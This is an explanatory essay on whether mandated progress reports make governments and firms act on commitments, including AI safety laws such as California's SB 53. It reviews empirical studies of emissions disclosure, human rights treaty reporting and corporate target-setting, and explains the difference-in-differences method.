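# Do mandated progress reports make governments and firms act on safety commitments?

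## What a reporting duty is and how its effect can be measured

Governments and firms often make promises that take years to keep, such as cutting emissions or bringing a prison up to a lawful standard. To get these promises kept, courts, legislatures and treaty bodies frequently require the governments and firms to report their progress at fixed intervals. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether these reports lead to action or mostly create paperwork.

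The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and governments have made their own pledges at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Some of these voluntary promises are turning into law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, came first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe the law's approach. The companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check.

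### Terms

A *commitment* is a stated promise to do something or reach a target, whether or not it is legally binding. A *progress report* is a periodic account of how far a party has carried out a commitment, and a *reporting duty* is a legal, treaty or contractual obligation to deliver progress reports at set times. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. *Follow-through* means carrying out the commitment. A company can fully satisfy a reporting duty without any follow-through by reporting truthfully and on time that it has done nothing.

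A *self-report* is a report written by the party whose conduct it describes, with no outside check. *Verification* means checking a report against evidence that the reporting party does not control. For example, an inspector might take a water sample instead of reading the factory's logbook. The new American laws differ on verification. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that Illinois requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, while California only requires them to disclose whether they did. *Third-party input* is information that unions, NGOs, experts or affected people may submit to the body reviewing a report. A *monitor* is an independent person or team assigned to check and report on compliance.

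Progress reports play a large part in two arrangements. Under a *supervised order*, a judge keeps the case open after ruling and receives progress reports. Lawyers also call this a structural interdict, a continuing mandamus or, when the parties have agreed to it, a consent decree. Under *pledge and review*, each party sets its own commitment and its progress is then reviewed. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states write pledges that are not legally binding and report on them every two years. In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland divide any such review into an input (usually a state's self-report), an examination by experts or other states, and an output (usually a set of non-binding recommendations).

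*Displacement* is a fall in the reported harm that is matched by a rise where no report is required. For example, a factory displaces harm when it must report its use of one solvent and switches to another that it does not have to report. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models.

### The chain from promise to action

A progress report does nothing by itself to the thing it describes. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, who studied American disclosure laws, put the difficulty in terms of signals. A technical standard or a tax gives a firm an unambiguous one. A disclosure rule leaves the firm to decide whether, when and how to change, and relies on other people's reactions to the information to make changing worth its while. They describe an "action cycle" in which an organisation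 produces information, users notice it and act on it, and the organisation notices their response and acts in turn. Progress reports need one more step at the front, because a promise is usually vaguer than anything an official can count. The full chain then has five links:

1. Someone turns the commitment into a measure.
2. The party reports on that measure.
3. Someone reads the report.
4. The reader responds.
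5. The reporting party acts on the response.

Restaurant hygiene grades, which Los Angeles County adopted in 1997, are an everyday example of a reporting duty. An inspector scores each kitchen on a 100-point checklist, taking off points for problems such as rodent droppings, twice-served food and unwashed hands, and the restaurant displays an A, B or C in its window. The restaurant's commitment is to serve safe food.

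A restaurant hygiene grade won't make food safer if any one step fails, even if the others work. The checklist may leave out fridge temperature, so a kitchen can earn an A and still poison people. The owner may put the card where diners can't see it, or leave up an old one. Diners who order by phone don't see the card at all. A traveller at an airport may see the C but have nowhere else to eat. The owner may also respond to empty tables by offering a discount, or by cleaning the kitchen only in the week when the inspector usually comes.

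Diners see restaurant grades when they are choosing where to eat, and anyone can compare them. Fung and colleagues regard it as decisive that information fits into the routines in which people already make decisions, as these grades do. A hospital's published record of medical errors is much harder to use. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome can take a long investigation, many hospital stays are unplanned, and insurance and distance limit a patient's choice of hospital before they consult any report.

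The reader in the chain can be a judge, a minister or a committee of experts instead of a customer. Most commitments that courts and treaties deal with need such a reader, because people cannot choose between providers of services such as prisons. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By that definition, posting a report on a website provides transparency but not accountability, because no particular forum has to look at it. Bovens adds that one body can read the report and another can impose the consequences. An audit office, for example, exposes waste but usually cannot stop it, and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister.

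For AI, the difficulty can start with the disclosure rules themselves. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, and requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each company therefore chooses how to measure whether it has kept its commitments.

### Filing, follow-through and harm

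Discussions of compliance often conflate filing a report, carrying out a commitment and reducing the harm that prompted it, but one can occur without the others. The Paris Agreement has a separate procedure for roughly each of them. According to Raiser and colleagues, a compliance committee looks at procedural matters, such as whether a state has submitted its pledge on time and with the required information. A transparency framework tracks progress in implementing the pledge. Every five years, a "global stocktake" assesses all states' collective progress towards the goal of limiting warming. A state could satisfy the committee and meet its pledge in full, yet have pledged so little that warming continued much as before. The rules explicitly bar the stocktake from judging whether any single state's contribution is adequate.

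Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives whaling as a similar case. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect even though whalers changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch figures to look compliant, so some of the reported compliance was false. Most drivers break speed limits, but most probably still drive more slowly than they would with no limit, so a rule can do some good even when almost everyone breaks it.

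Raustiala distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. Compliance means that behaviour conforms to a rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the desired change in behaviour that the rule caused. Whether reporting duties work is a question about effectiveness. Answering it always requires a comparison with what the same governments or firms would have done if no one had required them to report, which nobody observed.

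### Why the effect is hard to measure

Selection complicates that comparison, because the parties that report may be the ones that meant to act anyway. The problem is clearest where reporting is voluntary, but it affects binding rules too. Raustiala notes that governments often wait to accept a demanding international rule until they are ready and able to comply with it. A domestic legislature may instead write a rule that matches what companies already do. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If those claims are true, excellent compliance with the statute would be weak evidence that it had changed anyone's conduct.

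The effect of a reporting duty is also hard to measure because the duty changes what people can see. In an invented example, a chemical plant has 40 leaks a year and records 10 of them. A new duty makes the managers look harder for leaks and repair some pipes, and the next year the plant has 30 leaks and records 25. Leaks have fallen by a quarter, but anyone judging by the published figures would see a rise to two and a half times the earlier number and conclude that the duty had backfired. AI incident reports can cause the same confusion, because a rising count may mean more incidents or more candour.

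Harm may also fall for reasons unrelated to the promise. Raustiala points out that after the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because factories that had stopped producing had also stopped polluting. A review of the figures from those years would have recorded a success that would probably vanish once the economies recovered.

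### Difference-in-differences

The standard way to account for a trend of this kind is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that came under a rule with the change over the same period in a group that did not. The numbers below are invented and represent average pollution per plant.

| | Before the duty | After the duty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that must report | 100 | 85 | −15 |
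| Plants that need not report | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −7 |

The reporting plants improved by 15 points, from 100 to 85. Plants with no duty improved by 8 points over the same period, perhaps because cleaner machinery got cheaper. If the reporting plants would have improved by the same 8 points without the duty, its estimated effect is the remaining 7 points, not the 15 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

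Everything hangs on that "if", which economists call the parallel-trends assumption: without the rule, the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

where Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are a plant's pollution before and after the duty's starting date in a world where the duty never applied to it, D = 1 marks the plants that did come under the duty, and E is the average. The left-hand side contains the thing nobody can observe, since the reporting plants did in fact have to report. The assumption permits some selection. Reporting plants may be dirtier or cleaner than the others to begin with, so long as they were not already on a different path. If the law happened to cover the plants whose owners had new filters on order, and these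 would have dropped to 88 regardless, the true effect is 3 points and the method has more than doubled it.

The estimated effect can also depend on the choice of scale when the two groups start at different levels. Suppose the reporting plants had begun at 200 and fallen to 170, while the others went from 100 to 92 as before. If the reporting plants would have fallen by 8 points without the duty, as the others did, the duty lowered their figure by 22 points. If they would have fallen by 8 per cent, to 184, the duty lowered it by 14 points. Both are reasonable readings of "parallel trends", but they cannot both be right. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) treats this dependence on scale as one reason to regard parallel trends as a strong assumption, and argues that researchers should not, in general, class difference-in-differences with the designs that approximate an experiment.

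The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the rule starts and that the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. Reporting duties can easily violate both assumptions. If owners began cleaning up when the legislature passed the law, a year before the first report was due, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect and the estimate is too small. Displacement violates the second assumption. In the table's example, suppose both groups would have reached 90 without the duty, but firms moved 2 points' worth of dirty work from each reporting plant to a plant with no duty. Total pollution for a pair of plants is then 177 instead of 180, a real reduction of 3 points. The method still shows 7, because it counts the transferred pollution once as an improvement at the first plant and again as a worse trend at the second.

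Researchers commonly test for parallel trends by checking whether outcomes in the two groups moved together in the years before the rule. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence, so passing one does not prove the trends were parallel. They also note that the usual margins of error are valid only with many independent units in each group. A study of factories can meet that requirement, but a study of frontier AI developers probably cannot, because SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The developers left for comparison are smaller firms with different products and much less money.

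For most reporting duties, the evidence will combine statistical comparisons that state their assumptions with case histories that trace which steps between reporting and action took place. People who design and study these duties interpret that evidence in three ways. Some think that publishing progress is enough, because customers, investors, voters and rival firms will then put pressure on governments and firms to act. Others think that reports tend to replace action, because a party that has filed one can look as if it has kept its promise. A third group thinks that reports work only when they go to someone who can question them, check them and impose consequences.

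## The case that publishing progress is enough to change conduct

People who trust publication usually start from the premise that most governments and firms mean to keep their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American legal scholars who had both served in government, built a theory of treaties on that premise in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that a state helps write the treaties it joins, so it seldom signs one that goes against its interests. Once its officials have adopted a rule, following it takes less effort than reopening the question each time. Chayes and Chayes attributed most failures to comply to vague treaty language, a shortage of money or trained staff, and the years that can pass before a new law changes what people do.

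Chayes and Chayes wanted treaty members to manage compliance instead of enforcing it, because punishment does not fix problems such as unclear rules or a lack of technical capacity, and sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. Under their approach, each state reports what it has done. The other members and the treaty's staff look for states that have fallen behind, ask them why, and offer technical help or a clearer rule where needed. A state that can see from the reports that its neighbours are cutting pollution also has less reason to fear that it is acting alone. A government that still does not comply has to keep justifying itself to others whose cooperation it needs on trade, loans or security, and Chayes and Chayes thought this would get most states to comply.

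They claim that a report can work without a judge or a penalty behind it, but only if other states read it. Accounting researchers who study disclosure laws have tested a stronger claim, that a firm will change its conduct once its figures become public, even if no official is assigned to respond.

### Pressure at home

A state that joins the UN Convention against Torture must report to a committee of ten independent experts within a year, and then every four years. The committee questions the state's delegation in public and publishes its conclusions. National human rights groups can send in their own accounts, known as shadow reports, and can quote the committee's conclusions in parliament, in court and to the press.

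In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons compiled data on these state reports and found that participation in the process was associated with less pervasive torture. They argue that the reports work mainly through domestic politics. Campaigners wrote shadow reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators discussed torture law and practice. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they added three other routes: officials who prepare and defend a report absorb the treaty's standards, ministries learn how to collect the information, and the committee's conclusions accumulate into a body of law.

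States do not report at random, and many report late. Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, calculated in 2012 that only 16 per cent of the reports due to the UN's human rights treaty bodies in 2010 and 2011 had arrived on time. A government that reports on time may already have been trying to stop torture. Following the same country over time reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a new government may catch up on its reports and reform its police in the same year.

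### A test on American factories

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program allows a sharper comparison. Congress funded it in 2008, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished the rule in October 2009. From January 2010 large industrial sites, mostly those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, had to measure their emissions, often for each boiler or furnace. The programme covered more than 6,200 facilities that year, which together produced roughly half of all American emissions. Sites certify their own reports. EPA runs electronic checks on them and can fine violators up to $37,500 a day, though it took no enforcement action in the programme's first decade or so.

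EPA did not publish the 2010 figures until January 2012. For two years, plants measured their emissions without anyone outside the agency seeing the results, and most had never published such figures before. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) uses this delay to separate the effect of publishing from the effect of measuring.

The comparison group was Canadian plants, which had been reporting under Canada's own scheme since 2004. The two economies move together, their energy markets are tightly connected, and public interest in climate change follows a similar course in both. Tomar studied the years 2010 to 2013 and left out power stations, which already reported in detail, along with municipal waste sites, non-corporate owners and the whole of California. The result therefore does not cover the power stations, and nobody should apply it to the programme's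 total tonnage. In simplified form the model is

ln(E) = β × (US × After) + controls + plant effect + industry-year effect

where E is a plant's yearly emissions and "US × After" equals 1 for an American plant from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise. The controls include regional gas prices, the sector's output and energy-efficiency rules. The plant effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a site, and the industry-year effect absorbs anything that hits a whole industry at once, such as a slump in demand for steel.

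The remaining term, β, is a difference-in-differences. Tomar estimated it at −0.082, and since e^(−0.082) − 1 is about −0.079, American plants cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent relative to Canadian ones once the data became public. Because the model uses logarithms, its parallel-trends assumption is that emissions in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, not the same number of tonnes.

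American and Canadian emissions moved together from 2010 to 2011 and then diverged. A single year-to-year change is weak evidence of parallel trends, so Tomar extended the series back to 2008 by estimating American plants' earlier emissions from the carbon monoxide they already reported to a separate EPA inventory. The same fuel burned under the same conditions gives off carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in a constant ratio. The estimated emissions also ran roughly parallel to Canada's.

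Shale gas is the obvious rival explanation, because plentiful American gas could have led plants to switch from dirtier fuels in the same years. Tomar controlled for the previous year's regional gas price, which accounts for shale gas only to the extent that its effect shows up in that price.

The plants do not seem to have cut emissions by moving work abroad or producing less. The cuts came mainly from industries such as cement and concrete, whose production is hard to move. Carbon dioxide per unit of output fell by roughly 7 per cent, nearly as much as total emissions did, although that estimate was no longer statistically significant when Tomar added every control. American firms also raised capital spending by 2.5 per cent of assets relative to Canadian firms, which suggests that they bought new equipment. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

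### Comparison with peers

Tomar attributes most of this to benchmarking. A cement manager usually knows roughly how much cement a local competitor sells, because the two bid for the same customers. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per tonne and look for the reason.

The publication delay can be used to check this. In 2012 managers could look up their competitors' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Tomar ranked American plants by carbon intensity against others in the same industry and state, estimating production from pollutants that rise with output. Only the 2010 rank predicted how much a plant cut its emissions in 2012. If dirty plants had just been moving towards the average, the 2011 rank should have predicted the cuts better. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it compares American plants only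 with each other and so does not depend on Canada being a good match.

Other results give weaker support to the same conclusion. The spread of emissions within American industries narrowed by 20 or 31 per cent, depending on the measure. Plants whose owners often looked up other companies' financial filings cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than the rest, but the difference was statistically significant only in a larger sample where firms were matched with 60 per cent accuracy. The combustion processes plants used also became 6.3 per cent more similar to those of low-emitting neighbours and 3.4 per cent less similar to those of high-emitting ones. However, Tomar had no Canadian data on processes for comparison, and the extra emissions cuts at plants that made these shifts were not statistically significant.

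Benchmarking requires published figures detailed enough to show managers where rivals do better, and rivals that do much the same work. Thousands of factories with boilers meet both conditions. A national government reporting on its only prison service meets neither condition very well, and neither does a firm whose competitors each choose their own measures.

### The expectation of regulation

EPA set up the programme mainly to collect data for future climate rules, including a possible price on carbon. The prospects for a carbon price faded during 2009 and 2010, but the political setting still seems to have mattered. After publication, plants in states whose senators had stronger records of voting for climate bills cut emissions by a further 5.1 per cent. House voting records made no significant difference. To check that this was not just a fixed difference between states, Tomar followed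 plants as their senators changed. A typical increase in the senators' support for climate bills went with a 3.9 per cent fall in emissions after publication and no significant fall before it.

Tomar found little sign of pressure from anyone else. Around the publication date, the share prices of high-emitting firms moved much like those of low-emitting ones. Emissions fell no more in states where more people believe that humans cause climate change, or in industries that sell mainly to consumers. EPA's proposed rule drew 766 letters about its largest category of emissions. Manufacturers objecting to the burden wrote most of them, environmental advocates wrote seven, and investors wrote none.

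Public anger probably depends on the kind of harm. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, an older American scheme for reporting chemical pollution, journalists and environmentalists focused on the worst performers. Toxic fumes harm people who live nearby and can organise, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide adds a tiny amount to warming everywhere. For greenhouse gas reports, the audience that mattered was apparently a legislature that might act.

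That finding supports the case for publication but also limits it. Firms can change their conduct when no penalty is in force, but they may do so partly because they think one could follow. Publication would presumably do less where managers are confident that no law is coming.

### What managers attend to

Tomar's results do not support the argument, often made by supporters of reporting, that measuring is useful in itself because managers act on what they have to count. In 2010 and 2011, plants measured their emissions and reported them privately to EPA, but emissions did not fall significantly. One of the more precise estimates put the effect between a fall of 3.1 per cent and a rise of 11 per cent, so a small benefit remains possible. These estimates also rely on the carbon monoxide method, which explained 42 per cent of the variation when Tomar checked it against actual emissions.

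British evidence suggests that where firms publish a figure affects their conduct. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these firms with others in Europe. The British firms cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

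The exact size of this effect is uncertain. Tomar cites an estimate from Downar and colleagues that emissions fell by 14 per cent, and one of 12 per cent from Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2021), which studies the same British mandate. Such estimates can change with the firms in the sample, the choice of comparison group and the source of the emissions data. A cautious estimate of the fall would be around a tenth.

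According to Tomar, the emissions data in both British studies were already available elsewhere before the mandate. If publication worked only by giving outsiders new information, repeating the figures in an annual report should have done very little. American mines are a cleaner example. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the mine safety regulator already posted the same records online. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), compared these mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that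 the mines were doing something that reduced their output.

An annual report goes through the board to investors and lenders, so figures once kept in a compliance office reach people with authority over budgets. American plants measured their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 and 2011 without that exposure. Together, these studies suggest that measuring changes conduct when managers know that someone whose opinion matters to them will see the results.

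In experiments, prompting individuals to monitor their progress also helps them reach their goals. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined 138 studies, with almost 20,000 participants, that randomly assigned some people to a programme prompting them to monitor their progress towards a goal. Those people did better than the others by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Monitoring helped more when people wrote their progress down, or when they reported it to others or made it public.

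Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than any of the studies of firms and states, but the evidence is less directly relevant to governments and firms. Many participants were pursuing personal goals such as losing weight, so the person recording progress also wanted the result and could bring it about. In a ministry or a company, one office writes the report, another controls the money, and the leaders may have made the commitment under pressure.

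### What publication leaves unexplained

None of the plants or mines in these studies had made a commitment. EPA required the plants to report their emissions but set no target for reducing them. The studies therefore show that disclosing a harm can reduce it, but they don't directly test whether progress reports lead governments and firms to carry out commitments. The torture convention is the closest case, because its members have accepted an obligation and report on how they are meeting it, but the evidence on it is also the most vulnerable to selection bias.

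The effects are also modest. A fall of 8 per cent across thousands of plants is worth having, and it may be cheap for a rule that only requires firms to report data. But a firm that has pledged to halve its emissions needs pressure that continues after the easy repairs. Tomar's estimates show American emissions falling further in 2013 but do not show whether the rate would last for decades. The rise in capital spending became statistically insignificant over the longer run, which looks more like a single round of improvements than a lasting change in how the firms invest.

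Chayes and Chayes's theory is weakest when a party understands its promise and can keep it but prefers not to. Requests for an explanation can expose such a party, but the theory then relies on the party caring about its standing. Some parties don't care much, and many companies have quietly dropped their own published targets with little reaction.

All of these schemes also rely to some degree on what the reporting party chooses to report. Tomar argues that misreporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because plants would also have had to falsify their carbon monoxide and process records. The test for offshoring is less informative about work that moved to smaller American sites below the reporting threshold, a form of displacement that other researchers have found among power companies.

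### The American programme since 2025

In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of the programme. According to the Federal Register (2026), about 8,200 facilities, fuel and gas suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites submit data each year. The proposal would permanently end the reporting requirement for 46 source categories and for natural gas distribution. The rest of the oil and gas industry would not have to report again until reporting year 2034, a date EPA (2025) attributes to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. None of the sites would have to report data for 2025.

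The agency has so far postponed the reports but not abolished them. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 figures from 31 March to 30 October. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that the agency expected to finish the repeal by then. Instead, on 8 October it issued another rule that moved the deadline to 10 March 2027. EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the agency is still reassessing the programme and wants more time to consider comments. By early December 2026 it had not issued a final repeal. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, announced on 23 November that it had asked a court to strike down the latest delay.

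EPA defends the change partly by saying that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", according to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. Tomar's estimate of a 7.9 per cent cut at the plants in the study contradicts that, if a cut of that size is material.

The oil and gas industry's conduct also suggests that published figures have some influence on companies. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that many of them publicly asked EPA to keep its greenhouse gas reporting programme while privately pressing it to weaken a revised method for counting methane. One consultant predicted in 2025 that the method would multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten, and another later put the general increase at about 16 per cent. At a private trade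 meeting in 2023, an analyst called the change a "major PR headache" and wondered how companies would explain it to investors.

Companies would have little reason to fight over how to calculate the figures if they expected nobody to read them. The gas producer EQT has already cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025.

A repeal would in principle allow a second test of the case for publication. If plants cut emissions because competitors and senators could see them, emissions should rise again relative to Canada's once nobody can. But the repeal would also end collection of the data researchers need to check this. They could use estimates based on carbon monoxide instead, but Tomar built the model for those estimates with the programme's own data.

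## The case that reports take the place of action

Sceptics accept that states usually comply with treaties that carry no real penalties, but draw a different conclusion from this than Chayes and Chayes did. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that most treaties ask for only a small departure from what states would have done anyway, so they are easy to keep and states would gain little by breaking them.

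They illustrate this with an invented school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed school music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

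Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the promised cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Either country can punish cheating by going back to high tariffs for a while. With an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

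On this view, a progress report can expose cheating, but whether it gets a state to keep a demanding promise depends on how other states respond. Between the world wars, American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

Several famous agreements look shallow by this standard. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. World trade obligations did become stricter, but so did enforcement. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object, whereas states had used sanctions only once under the previous system.

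The argument is hard to test because it depends on estimating what states would have done with no treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. They also concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They doubt that these treaties count, because the Soviet system needed for the comparison no longer existed. A defender of Chayes and Chayes could fairly object that this sets aside the cases that fit the sceptics' theory worst.

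Human rights treaties are harder for Chayes and Chayes to explain, since these treaties ask some governments for large changes. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), argued that governments often ratify such treaties as window dressing and go on abusing people, although they found better practice in countries with strong links to international NGOs. In *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014), the legal scholar Eric Posner argued that the treaties had made little difference. He described vague obligations and expert committees with too few resources to review state reports properly and no power to compel anyone. Creamer and Simmons's later results on torture suggest otherwise, though selection may explain them.

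### How a report can replace the work

If most promises are easy to keep, many reports add nothing. Sceptics go further and claim that a report can make action less likely, which could happen only if reporting relieved the pressure to act.

Suppose an organisation earns credit, such as favourable press or a better environmental rating, as soon as it makes a promise. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the chance that anyone notices a failure, and *L* the resulting loss to the organisation. If it cares only about money, it will follow through when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The credit does not affect this decision because the organisation has already received it. A progress report is supposed to raise *p*, but a vague one leaves *p* about where it was, or even lowers it if readers assume that someone is dealing with the problem and stop asking.

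The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of this kind, known as *symbolic compliance*, from the history of employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these changed how people were treated and others did not. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance without closely examining whether they worked, so employers in effect helped to set the standard that courts applied to them.

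Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, raised a similar worry about outside checks in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor who cannot inspect all of an organisation's work often examines its internal control systems instead. The organisation then learns to keep good records of its controls, and the audit reassures the public about work that the auditor has not seen. If Power is right, adding verification to a reporting duty will help only when the verifier examines the organisation's conduct directly.

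### Targets that ended in 2020

Edelman and Power explain how paperwork could replace action. Corporate emissions targets let researchers count how often firms miss a promise and see what consequences they face. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. These firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year, about 5 per cent of the world total.

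The data came from CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, which uses a yearly questionnaire to ask companies about any emissions targets in force that year and their progress towards them. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from energy it bought. On average, the firms had promised a cut of 24 per cent.

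The researchers classified each target by the firm's last questionnaire entry on it. A target counted as achieved if that entry gave its progress as 100 per cent or its status as achieved. The remaining targets counted as failed if their last entry was in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, and as "disappeared" if it was earlier. For example, a firm might announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and leave the target out from 2019 onwards.

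| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Share of all firms | 60.8% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Firms whose outcome the media covered | 48 | 3 | 0 |

The count of disappearances is probably too low, because the researchers excluded firms that stopped answering CDP altogether and counted a firm as a success if it met one target and dropped another.

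A target's disappearance did not always mean that the firm had missed it. Some firms seem to have replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and as a group the firms whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that reported success. But they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Where a target that disappeared was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the firm's own figures, and 63 per cent of these firms would have missed their targets. Only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain the pattern.

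The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed openly. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the shortfall, and only 16 used a word such as "failed" or "missed". All three firms that received media coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan) had admitted the failure themselves, so journalists do not appear to have uncovered any failure independently. If press coverage were the only way anyone noticed, *p* would be about 3 in 88, and the loss after discovery would have to be more than 29 times the cost of meeting the target to make follow-through worthwhile.

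Jiang and colleagues found little sign that firms were penalised for missing their targets. Share prices and trading volumes barely moved when the results came out. Compared with firms that had met their targets, failed firms saw no significant change in environmental shareholder proposals, in the tone of media coverage or in their scores from two environmental rating providers. The general result held after allowing for the pandemic, earlier news about progress and the ambition of the target, though firms that missed unambitious targets did get a lower environmental score from one provider, MSCI.

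Firms had benefited from setting the targets. The media covered the announcements of 89 firms, but the outcomes of only 51. Investors did not react measurably to the announcements, but the tone of media coverage and the environmental scores from both rating providers improved significantly. Firms that set their targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. The researchers suggest that those firms may have noticed that nobody was checking.

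This is strong evidence that firms get credit early and are penalised little for failing. It is weaker evidence that they face no penalty at all, because a study that followed 88 firms for a single year after they missed their targets could miss a small one. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6 and 4 per cent relative to expectations around the time of news articles about their failures, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are too few to prove much, but if the falls were a reaction to the news, investors punished the firms that had been candid. The study also cannot show whether any firm would have cut emissions more if it had never announced a target.

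### Whether reporting makes conduct worse

Showing that reports replace action requires evidence that organisations behave worse than they would have without reporting. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, came close to testing this. They studied the UN Global Compact, which the UN launched in 2000 to encourage companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive sign a letter of support, and must then publish an annual "Communication on Progress", which the Compact does not verify. During most of the period studied, a company could go four years without filing before the Compact removed it.

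Berliner and Prakash compared 42 American members with other listed American firms between 2000 and 2010, in a sample of 2,950 firms. They used ratings that list a firm's "strengths", such as recycling programmes and written human rights policies, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste and labour controversies. They treated strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Earlier research supports this for the environmental ratings, where concerns matched firms' actual pollution but strengths did not.

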